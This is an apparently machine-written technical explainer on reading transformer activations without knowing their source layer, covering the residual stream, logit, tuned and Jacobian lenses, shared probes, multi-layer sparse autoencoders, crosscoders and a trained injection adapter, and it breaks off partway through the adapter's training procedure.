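# Decoding neural network activations without knowing which layer they come from

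## Network layers, activations, and reading without a layer label

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer revises these vectors, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers.

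People can't tell what an activation encodes by looking at its numbers, so researchers build readers, which are tools that turn an activation into a class (such as a positive or negative film review), a word, or a description in ordinary language. Most readers either work on only one layer or receive a layer label, which identifies the layer the activation comes from, such as layer 5. A layer-agnostic reader works on several layers and receives only the activation. Whether this can work depends on what activations from different layers have in common.

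### The residual stream

They have a good deal in common by construction. A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result. Writing h(l) for the activation at layer l:

h(l+1) = h(l) + what the layer adds

The addition has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and then a small network called an MLP works on each position separately. Expanding the equation layer by layer shows that any activation is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

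Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and only vectors with the same number of entries can be added, so every layer has to use the same d dimensions (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). A tool that accepts a vector from layer 3 will therefore accept one from layer 30. It may also be able to decode both, because whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

Although the layers share a space, the direction that represents a concept can change from one layer to another. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another, and nothing forces the two maps to use the same direction for the same concept. For example, in a two-dimensional stream, the direction (1, 0) might represent "this text is French" at layer 5. If a later layer responds to that direction by adding (−1, 1), the direction for French becomes (0, 1). A reader that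 looks for (1, 0) will then fail to detect French, even though the vector is still in the same two-dimensional space.

This sort of rewriting is plausible in real models because so many neurons share the stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers before layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of what is already there. The cleared direction could then carry something else.

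Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured how much activations change from one layer to the next. Activations at neighbouring layers pointed in fairly similar directions, more so in larger models. The paper also confirmed that activations grow longer with depth. Small changes in direction can accumulate, though. If each layer turned the vector 18 degrees the same way (a cosine similarity of 0.95 between neighbours), activations five layers apart would be at right angles.

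(The literature uses the word "basis" for two different questions here. Elhage and colleagues argued that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, for all layers together, without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice individual coordinates do have special significance, and provisionally blames the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm. Neither point settles whether layer 5 and layer 25 use the same direction for the same concept, which is what matters for a layer-agnostic reader.)

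### Features, contrasts and injection

An activation usually mixes many kinds of information, including the current token, its position, the topic, and what is likely to come next. To train or test a reader, one wants vectors with simpler, roughly known meanings. Most of these vectors come from two sources.

One is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Lawson and colleagues use, an activation x becomes a list of scores z, and the scores become an approximation x̂ of the original:

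z = ReLU(TopK(Ex − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest scores (32 in their default setting) and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative scores to zero. Each column of D is a decoder vector, the direction the SAE adds when the matching score is above zero. A feature is a direction together with the inputs on which it is active. For example, one feature in an SAE from the company Goodfire is active on code that defines event listeners and callback functions. A decoder vector is not an activation, since no single token produced it, but it still has a layer of origin because people usually train a separate SAE for each layer.

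The other source is the contrastive vector, which is the activation for a prompt on one topic minus the mean activation over many topics. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) ran prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took the activation at the last token, and subtracted the mean. The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as the fact that a user has just asked a question, and leaves mostly the topic. They then tested a reader trained on these vectors with a prompt from outside the set, about propagating gradients back through a neural network. The reader gave descriptions such as "backpropagation in neural networks", a term that does not occur in the prompt.

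Injection produces a description of a vector by placing it into a model's processing at a placeholder token. The technique goes back to two papers from 2024. One of them, *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), relies on the fact that a language model can repeat or summarise a message in its prompt. *SelfIE* ran the model on a prompt consisting of a placeholder and the request "Please repeat the previous message". At one chosen layer, it overwrote the vector at the placeholder with an activation saved from an earlier run on a different text. The model then continued as usual, and its answer served as the description. Most of the experiments used the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, with five placeholders overwritten at layer 3, whichever layer the activation came from.

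*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this. The user chooses the prompt that receives the vector, the position and layer where it goes in, the model that describes it, and a function f that transforms it first. If f(h) = h, the vector goes in unchanged. In one example, the model describes the activation for the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The descriptions mention first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. So what an activation encodes can change with depth, separately from any change in the direction that encodes it.

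A model's description of an injected activation may include information that the activation did not contain. If the model writes that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, the activation may have held only "Mount Everest", and the model may have added the rest through ordinary next-word prediction.

The layer an activation comes from is easy to confuse with the layer where it is injected. The builder fixes the injection layer, and "layer-agnostic" refers only to the source layer.

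### Four ways to handle depth

Readers differ in how much information they get about the source layer. The current natural language autoencoder in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) works only with layer 24 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One model describes an activation in words, and a second reconstructs the activation from those words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations from three depths, with the layer number in the prompt. Pepper and colleagues trained one small adapter, which transforms the vector before injection, on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B without giving it a layer label. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a reader that gets activations from five neighbouring layers together.

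| Arrangement | What the reader receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-specific | An activation that always comes from the same layer | Layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* |
| Layer-conditioned | An activation from one of several layers, plus the layer label | Prompts that begin "Layer 18", in Karvonen and colleagues |
| Layer-agnostic | An activation from any of several layers, and nothing else | One adapter for 32 layers, in Pepper and colleagues |
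| Several layers at once | Activations from a set of layers together | Layers 21 to 25, in *Building Better Activation Oracles* |

A layer-agnostic reader is trained on vectors from many layers but takes only one vector of d numbers at a time. A reader of several layers at once instead needs the vectors from all of them for every answer. Lawson and colleagues first tried the second approach for their SAE, joining the activations from all layers into one long vector. They gave it up mainly because using a single set of features for the whole stack made it hard to follow information from layer to layer.

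The original SelfIE procedure was already layer-agnostic, since the model was not told which layer the activation came from. Chen and colleagues justified this by hypothesizing that the layers should end up with a unified representation because they all add to the same residual stream. They tested the procedure on text-based games by asking for the state of an object, and recovered 60–80% of that information. The procedure worked across layers without any training, though it worked better on later ones.

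### Why do without the label

The simplest reason to use one reader for all layers is convenience, since a layer-specific approach to Llama-3.1-8B requires training, storing and checking 32 readers. A single reader doesn't necessarily save computing time, however. Lawson and colleagues note that training one SAE on all layers takes about as much computing time as training one per layer on the same number of tokens.

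Finding the best layer is a bigger nuisance. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a peak at layer 22, or 62% depth, after a sweep. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares six depths of the smaller Qwen3-4B and finds layer 27 best. Rules of thumb from other models can fail. In the Qwen-2.5 family, Pepper and colleagues found the best layer at 63–73% depth for three model sizes and at 38% for the fourth. A layer-agnostic reader lets the user try every layer without training anything new, though early layers will probably still give worse descriptions.

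*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a readout that recovers a model's next sub-goal from about layer 40 onwards. The paper warns against concluding that the sub-goal first appears there. The readout relies on attention heads that sit mostly in layers 40 to 50, so it may work poorly on earlier layers. When a reader is tied to a narrow band of layers, its failure elsewhere doesn't show whether the information is absent or just unreadable with that tool.

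The remaining reason is scientific. If a single reader works throughout the stack, that is some evidence about how the network is organised. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) offers a small example from outside trained readers: attention heads applied to activations from layers other than their own still gave interpretable output. And the single adapter for 32 layers did about as well as 32 separate ones. How much follows from such results depends on which of these claims one takes them to support:

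- The reader is not told the layer.
- The reader could not work the layer out from the vector.
- The same concept has the same direction at every layer.

Whether a decoder receives the layer label depends on its design, which a description of the method normally makes clear. But a decoder can also receive the label indirectly. The tuned lens, a method for turning activations into next-word predictions, has a separately fitted matrix for every layer. Anyone who picks the layer-12 matrix for a layer-12 activation has supplied the label, even if no layer number appears in any prompt.

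Even without a layer label, the reader can probably often infer the layer from the activations. Activation vectors get longer with depth, so length alone is a clue. Many readers discard length. Pepper and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 in training, and the oracle in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) keeps only the direction, though its prompt states the layer anyway. Direction may still reveal the depth, since early activations mostly encode the token itself and later ones encode more of the surrounding text. The direct test would be to train a classifier to guess the layer from exactly the vectors that the reader gets. This test is needed even when the adapter is simple. An adapter of the form f(h) = αh + b, with one scale and one bias vector for all inputs, cannot treat layer 5 differently from layer 19, but the language model that receives its output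 can.

A working layer-agnostic reader does not establish that the network represents each concept with the same direction at every layer. A reader with enough capacity could learn one direction for "Plato" at layer 5 and another at layer 25. Shared directions also would not prevent a reader from identifying the layer. If every activation were the sum of a fixed concept vector and a layer-specific offset, the concept would keep its direction across layers, and the offset would still identify the layer.

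A reader would need the layer label if the same vector meant different things at different layers. For example, if "cat" and "dog" swapped directions somewhere between layer 5 and layer 25, a layer-agnostic reader that got them right at one depth would get them wrong at the other. Success at both depths rules out swaps of this kind, at least for the concepts tested. Each concept could still move, as depth increases, to directions that nothing else has used. There may be room for that, since the topic vectors that Pepper and colleagues took from layer 19 have over 90% of their variance in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the space could hold about twenty sets of that size without overlap.

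## Lenses, probes and feature dictionaries shared across layers

Lenses, probes and feature dictionaries are the simplest decoders, and they don't produce sentences. A lens turns an activation into a ranking of words, a probe turns it into a score for one concept, and a feature dictionary such as an SAE turns it into a short list of features. Most of these decoders are linear or close to it, so we can derive mathematically how much worse they perform when a concept changes direction between layers.

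### The logit lens

A language model already contains a reader for its own last layer. To predict the next token, it rescales the final activation (a step called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried the same step on activations from the middle of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The post, *interpreting GPT*, calls the method the logit lens:

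LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

The logit lens is layer-agnostic because it applies the same matrix to activations from every layer. It also requires no training.

In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, decoding the earliest layers often produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the model's eventual answer usually ranked near the top. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive".

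The post also explains how the lens could have failed. A network could rotate the vector at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would then return nonsense at every layer except the last. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector stays the same unless a layer changes it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, so another model could still rotate its vectors.

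Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works less well on the later models GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top word at more than half of the layers is often the input token. It also systematically favours some words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word frequencies differ from those of the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers (KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions). By the same measure, the real outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from one family differ by only 0.0068 bits.

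Even on GPT-2, a word's absence from the lens output is hard to interpret. One of nostalgebraist's prompts uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeats its beginning. The model correctly predicts "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranks the word low until the last few layers. The model may have retrieved the word from its earlier position only in the late layers, or may have already held it in a form that W_U can't decode. An addendum to the post found the first "plasma" unusually well preserved at its own position, which is consistent with late retrieval, but the lens alone can't show which explanation is right.

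### Lenses with one map per layer

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned map in front of the logit lens:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer, A_ℓ is a d × d matrix and b_ℓ is a vector. Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ, so the tuned lens is layer-specific. The reason, according to the documentation of the accompanying software library, *Tuned Lens*, is that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer".

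The vector b_ℓ corrects for the shift. Applying the logit lens at layer 10 assumes that the later layers add nothing. If they add something similar for every input, W_U was trained with that addition present, and b_ℓ can supply its average. The matrix A_ℓ handles rotation and stretching. The paper's evidence that a matrix is necessary comes from covariances, which record how the coordinates of the activations vary together. In Pythia 12B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, the covariances of two layers become less alike the further apart the layers are. A couple of coordinates with enormous variance also appear around layer 4 or 5 and dominate from then on, but the covariances still drift with depth when these coordinates are removed.

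To train the maps, Belrose and colleagues start each A_ℓ as the identity, which changes nothing, and adjust it until the lens's word probabilities match those of the model's final layer. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, training doesn't reward the map for learning facts that the model lacks. For Llama-3.1-8B, each map would contain about 16.8 million numbers, and all 32 together about 537 million.

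The experiment most relevant to layer-agnostic reading applies one layer's map to another layer's activations. Belrose and colleagues define a transfer penalty, which is the loss of the layer-ℓ map on layer ℓ′ minus its loss on layer ℓ. The loss is low when the lens gives high probability to the right next token. In Pythia 12B the penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers. They were higher where the two layers' covariances differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and covariance similarity. So a map fitted to one layer can be used to read nearby layers passably well, and the difference in covariance roughly indicates how far from its own layer the map remains usable.

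Maps trained on layers with the high-variance coordinates did worse on layers without them than maps transferred in the other direction. Some of this asymmetry may arise because the layers without these coordinates are the earliest ones. An early activation contains less information about the next word, so even a perfect decoder would have a higher loss there, and the penalty includes that extra loss even though it isn't a failure to transfer. Subtracting the loss of the map trained for ℓ′ would give a cleaner comparison. The experiment also tests only maps trained on one layer each. A single pair (A, b) trained on all layers together might do better than any of them.

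Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a newer lens and test it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens also has a matrix for each layer, but they calculate the matrix from the model instead of fitting it to the output. They ask how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones, and average the answer over positions and a thousand prompts:

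J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ, JacobianLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(J_ℓ h)

If J_ℓ is the identity, the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens still produces sensible words. In roughly the first third of the model, both produce mostly noise.

Gurnee and colleagues find the tuned lens less useful than the other two for looking at intermediate steps, because it tends to "skip ahead" to the final answer. The lens is trained to match the model's output, so if an early pattern reliably predicts the answer, the lens will learn to turn that pattern into the answer, whatever the model has worked out so far. A lens that matches the output better can therefore be a worse guide to what happens at a given depth.

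### Moving a probe to another layer

Unlike a lens, which covers the whole vocabulary, a linear probe detects one concept that somebody has chosen and labelled. It computes a score w·h + c from the activation h, a weight vector w and a constant c, and classifies the concept as present if the score is positive.

Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use, trained 480 probes, one for each pairing of six datasets with 80 layers. Researchers then pick the best layer, but their choice can change with the data they use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) repeats the choice eight times, holding out a different group of the data each time. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B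 and from 27 to 45 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests how well a probe trained on one layer works on another. The probes predict utilities, which are scores for how strongly a model prefers something. For every pair of layers, the paper applies the probe from one layer to activations from the other and correlates its predictions with utilities held out of training. Probes transferred well between any two layers from layer 26 onwards, but poorly between early and late layers in either direction.

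The weight vectors show the same division. Those from layers 29 to 59 all have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. Those from layers 2 to 17 are nearly orthogonal to the late group. Probes transferred within the second half of the network but not between the halves, so whether a probe transfers across layers seems to have no single answer. These results cover only one concept, and the boundary could well lie elsewhere for another.

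Two vectors of the same size are not necessarily similar enough for one probe to work on both. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, so a probe from one fits the other without modification. On trivia tasks, probes at layer 25 scored an average AUROC of 96.6 within one model and 48.0 when moved to the other. (AUROC is the percentage of positive–negative pairs that a probe ranks correctly, so 50 is chance.) Any transfer between the layers of one network therefore comes from the shared residual stream or from training, rather than from the matching dimensions.

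The same paper gets the average back up to 94.0 by describing each activation relative to the activations for 300 fixed inputs, called anchors, instead of using its raw coordinates. One could also try this between layers, but the resulting probe wouldn't be layer-agnostic, because one has to know an activation's layer to compare it with the anchors' activations at that layer.

### How much can one probe keep?

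The transfer tests above apply a probe trained on one layer to other layers. A layer-agnostic probe would instead be trained on activations from many layers at once, and could be a compromise between them. Simple geometry gives an idea of how good that compromise can be.

Suppose a concept moves the activation by the same distance at two layers, but in directions 60 degrees apart. A probe along the first layer's direction keeps the full separation between positives and negatives at that layer and half of it at the second, because cos 60° = 0.5. A probe that bisects the angle is 30 degrees from each direction, so it keeps cos 30° = 0.87 of the separation at both layers. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, the bisecting probe keeps half the separation at both layers, while the first layer's probe scores positives below negatives at the second layer, because cos 120° = −0.5.

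The effect on accuracy depends on the noise. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their means are three standard deviations apart, and the noise is the same in every direction. A probe made for one layer is right 93% of the time. The bisecting probe is right 90% of the time when the directions differ by 60 degrees, and 77% when they differ by 120 degrees.

More layers make the compromise harder, but how much harder depends on how the directions are arranged. If 32 layers all used mutually orthogonal directions, the best single probe would keep 1/√32 = 0.18 of the separation at each, and accuracy would fall to about 60%. The late layers in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* are a far easier case. If 31 directions all have a cosine of at least 0.5 with one another, some single direction keeps at least 0.72 of the separation at every one of them, which means 86%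 accuracy under the same assumptions. That is a lower bound, and most of those layers are closer together than it assumes. (It also treats the probe's weights as the direction of the concept. They can differ, since a trained probe also tries to avoid noise.)

Rotation isn't the only problem. Suppose the direction stays the same, but everything shifts along it. On the probe's direction, negatives and positives project to 1 and 3 at one layer, and to 5 and 7 at another:

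| Threshold | First layer (1 and 3) | Second layer (5 and 7) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All correct | Calls everything positive | 75% |
| 4 | Calls everything negative | Calls everything positive | 50% |
| 6 | Calls everything negative | All correct | 75% |

No single threshold classifies more than 75% of the activations correctly, even though the concept has the same direction at both layers and is perfectly separable at each. Subtracting each layer's mean (2 and 6) would fix this, but choosing which mean to subtract requires knowing which layer the activation came from.

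A probe trained on both layers may also be able to cancel the shift between them, if the shift has a component unrelated to the concept. Suppose the second layer's activations differ from the first's by 4 along the concept's direction and by 3 along an unrelated one. A probe with weight 0.6 on the first direction and −0.8 on the second then gives the shift a score of 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Negatives score 0.6 and positives 1.8 at both layers, so a single threshold of 1.2 classifies everything correctly, though the separation shrinks from 2 to 1.2. A real residual stream has thousands of directions that a probe could use this way, so a failure to transfer a probe between two layers is weak evidence about whether a jointly trained probe would work.

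Stretching is the easiest problem to fix, because one can divide each activation by its own length without knowing its layer. But this changes the probe's input, and results about depth can depend heavily on preprocessing. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 probes across the layers of four models to find out which of 16 task categories become readable earliest. The ordering from the default preprocessing had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ordering from raw activations, and 0.10 with that from vectors scaled to length 1. The data covered only 215 prompts, so Bouwens draws conclusions only about broad early, middle and late phases. Anyone who builds a shared probe should try more than one kind of scaling before concluding that a layer lacks a concept.

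The angle between two directions also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If a few coordinates vary far more than the others, they can dominate every cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* therefore divides both sets of activations by the same standard deviations before comparing directions. The paper compares a model with its distilled version (trained further on another model's outputs) at the same layer, but the precaution makes just as much sense when comparing two layers.

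The compromise is unnecessary if activations from every layer are available. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, summarise the tokens within each layer, combine the summaries across layers, and classify the result. Their probes have between 100,000 and 35 million parameters and do well on safety and sentiment benchmarks. This is probably the better design for a company that already runs the model, but it can't be used to decode a single activation.

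### One dictionary for every layer

Probes need labels for a concept chosen in advance, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without labels. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues learns one set of features for all layers. It treats a token's activations at different layers as separate training examples, so a billion tokens and 24 layers give 24 billion examples. It is layer-agnostic because it uses an ordinary SAE encoder and decoder, with no input specifying the layer.

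The training objective needs one adjustment. Because activations grow longer with depth, a plain squared error would make the SAE concentrate on the late layers. Lawson and colleagues divide by the variance instead, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = ‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

The training loss includes a second term, weighted by 1/32, that trains "dead" features to reconstruct the remaining error so that they can become active again. A feature is dead if no activation from any layer has triggered it in the last 10 million training tokens.

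Across five Pythia models, the SAEs left 8–11% of the variance unexplained, which the paper describes as comparable to ordinary single-layer SAEs. They left more unexplained on two larger models, 21% for Gemma 2 2B and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing Gemma's activations with their reconstructions also raised its next-token loss by 1.48, compared with 0.35–0.76 for the other seven models. These results give some reason to doubt that a shared dictionary like this will work as well on large models without further development.

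The interesting question is whether the same feature is active at many layers. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues take a feature j and a token t, and turn the feature's scores at the different layers into a probability distribution:

P(layer ℓ | feature j, token t) = z_j(t, ℓ) / Σ z_j(t, ℓ′)

where z_j(t, ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ and the sum runs over all layers ℓ′. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at a single layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. One can calculate it for one token, or for all tokens together, and the answers can be very different. Imagine a feature that is active on "Paris" only at layer 3 and on "Rome" only at layer 9, equally strongly. For each token the variance is 0. For both tokens together, half of the activity is at layer 3 and half at layer 9, and the variance is 9.

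Real features tended to be active at different layers on different tokens, but within a narrow range of layers on any one token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single feature was active averaged 54–88% of the total variance over all features, and this share broadly increased with model size. It would be 0% if each feature were active at only one layer. On a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance over the dataset. For example, in a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, ratios of 70% and 5% would give a typical feature a standard deviation of about 5.8 layers over the dataset, but only 1.3 layers on any one token.

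Lawson and colleagues had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information. Instead, features were active in short bursts, possibly because a concept's direction rotates slightly at each layer until a different feature describes it better. The TopK step may also contribute. It keeps only the most active features, so a feature can be dropped when others become stronger, even if its direction is still present in the stream.

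The paper tests drift by adding the tuned lens's maps. This variant transforms each activation into something closer to the last layer's coordinates, runs the SAE, and then inverts the transformation:

x′ = x + (W_ℓ x + b_ℓ)

(W_ℓ plays the role of A_ℓ minus the identity.) If rotation between layers split concepts into several features, undoing it should make the features last across more layers. On single tokens, the activity did spread out more relative to each feature's total. Over the whole dataset, however, the spread fell to 37–41%, the opposite of what Lawson and colleagues expected. It is hard to conclude much from this mixed result. The tuned lens aligns layers only as far as that helps predict the next word, and it may leave other information misaligned or make the misalignment worse. Like the tuned lens, the variant also needs the layer label.

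### Crosscoders

A multi-layer SAE can only treat two activations as sharing a feature if they share a direction. In the earlier example, where the direction for French text changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it would need two features for French. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, drop this requirement. Their crosscoder reads the activations of one token at all layers together, computes a single list of feature scores f, and reconstructs every layer from it:

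f = ReLU(Σ E_ℓ h(ℓ) + b), ĥ(ℓ) = D_ℓ f + c_ℓ

Each layer has its own encoder matrix E_ℓ, decoder matrix D_ℓ and offset c_ℓ. Each feature therefore has a separate decoder vector for every layer, so a single "French" feature can have a different direction at each one. The training objective is the sum of the squared errors at all layers, plus a penalty for each feature equal to its score times the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. The penalty discourages long decoder vectors at layers where the feature does little to reduce the error.

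Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder did substantially better, so the separate SAEs must be learning much of the same structure repeatedly. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. The results are preliminary, and the team asks readers to treat them like a talk at a lab meeting.

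Most features were strongest at one layer and faded in earlier and later layers, often slowly enough to be present through most of the network. Their decoder vectors were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. One feature lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. In a further experiment on a single MLP, features present both before and after the MLP had directions that were only weakly related on average. This suggests that the drift may come from MLPs preserving many features but changing their directions.

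This is the best evidence here that a feature's direction changes across layers, but it depends on how a crosscoder defines a feature. A crosscoder counts two directions as one feature if they are active on the same inputs. If early layers represent "the word Paris" and later layers represent "a place in France", and the two nearly always occur together in the data, a crosscoder could merge them and report one feature whose direction drifts. A multi-layer SAE can make the opposite mistake and split one concept into several features because its direction rotates across layers. Neither tool's output shows which of these happened, so researchers need to examine the inputs or, better, run an experiment that changes the activation.

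The later *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* mentions that training across layers was quite sensitive to the settings. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues studied crosscoders that compare two models instead of two layers. They found that the features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret because they tended to be active on many inputs and to mix unrelated meanings. Features that a crosscoder assigns to a single layer might have the same problem, which would be worth checking before treating them as evidence of what that layer does.

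To make layers comparable, *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate SAE for each layer but pulls every feature towards the nearest token embedding, the vector a token has when it enters the network. Each feature is named after that token, so the names mean the same thing at every layer. In GPT-2-small, about 90% of the features in layers 0 to 10 had a cosine of at least 0.8 to some token, and reconstruction was no worse than with a standard SAE. In Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% of features reached that threshold at the first layer, but few did at the last. The training objective rewards this alignment, so the high percentages mainly show that alignment does little harm to reconstruction. The low share at Llama's last layer is more informative. Unlike GPT-2, Llama uses different vectors for incoming and outgoing tokens, so input embeddings may be the wrong reference for layers that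 are about to produce an output.

### Choosing a reader

The right method depends first on which data are available. Only the logit lens, a shared probe and the multi-layer SAE work as designed on a single activation of unknown depth. The others need either the layer label or the activations from every layer.

| Reader | What it needs | Suits | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | A quick look at later layers, with no training | Whether an early layer lacks a word or holds it in another form |
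| Tuned lens | One activation and its layer | Following how a prediction forms | Whether the model has already worked out the answer or the map has skipped ahead |
| Jacobian lens | One activation and its layer | Finding words that the model may be disposed to use later | Much about the first third of the network |
| Shared linear probe | One activation | Watching for a known concept at several depths | Anything about concepts that nobody labelled |
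| Multi-layer SAE | One activation | Finding features that recur at different depths | Whether two features are one concept that has rotated |
| Crosscoder | Activations from all layers | Counting a persistent concept once, and measuring its drift | What a single activation contains |

The lenses can also output only tokens. Gurnee and colleagues took vectors for various concepts and approximated each one with the 16 Jacobian-lens directions that fitted it best. These directions accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. That small part had most of the influence on the model's output about the concept, but a method restricted to single words leaves most of the vector undescribed.

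Probes and dictionaries don't have that limit, but the model may not use what they find. A probe can pick up a pattern that correlates with the label but plays no part in the model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues checked for this in the tuned lens by erasing directions from the activations of Pythia 410M, one at a time. At layer 18, the directions that mattered most to the lens's output also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. One can run the same check on a shared probe, but should do so at several depths, because a compromise direction may be close to what the model uses at one layer and far from it at another.

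## Training a small adapter to describe activations from any layer

*SelfIE* describes activations in ordinary sentences without any training, but the quality of the descriptions depends heavily on the length of the injected vector. Pepper and colleagues also inject the vector, but first pass it through a trained adapter so that the model can describe it more reliably.

### Why untrained injection is unreliable

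In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", but replaced the model's internal vector for "X" with an SAE decoder vector multiplied by a number called the injection scale. The model gave contradictory descriptions when the scale was too low, and descriptions generic enough to fit almost any word when it was too high.

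The model writes fluently at every scale, so the wording of a description doesn't show whether it is wrong. Pepper and colleagues injected the event-listener feature without any training. At scale 1 the model described it as a small hill, at scale 2 as a device that detects and reports events, and at scale 3 as a formal meeting.

Scale probably matters because Llama and Gemma layers normalise their input. After normalisation, the values are the same whether the injected vector is short or long, so what a layer adds to the residual stream doesn't grow with the vector. These additions quickly outweigh a short vector but barely change a long one.

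Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to pick the scale automatically. They measured how closely the last prompt token's activation at layer 16 resembled the injected vector, and how certain the model was about the first token of its answer. Keeping only the three candidates that these measures ranked highest, instead of all 32 per feature, raised agreement with existing automatic descriptions only from about 51% to 54%. The resemblance scores also differed between source layers, so a threshold for spotting failures has to be set for each layer, which is a problem when the source layer is unknown.

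### The training procedure

Pepper and colleagues train on pairs (h, y), where h is a vector and y is a description of it. Each step works like this:

1. Scale h to length 1.
2. Apply the adapter to get z = f(h).
3. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder token, with z in place of the placeholder's embedding. The prompt includes the beginning of the answer, up to an opening quotation mark.
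4. Compute the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct description a low probability.
5. Adjust the adapter to reduce the cross-entropy, leaving the model itself unchanged.

For a description of T tokens, the cross-entropy is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | prompt containing f(h), y_1, …, y_{t−1})

At each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, so training doesn't require it to generate any text. Every description ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker, so the adapter learns to make the model stop after one description.

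The model is frozen, but it still takes part in every step. To learn how z should change, one has to backpropagate the loss through all of the model's layers, which gives the gradient g = ∂L/∂z. For the adapter f(h) = αh + b, the rest is easy:

∂L/∂b = g, ∂L/∂α = g · h

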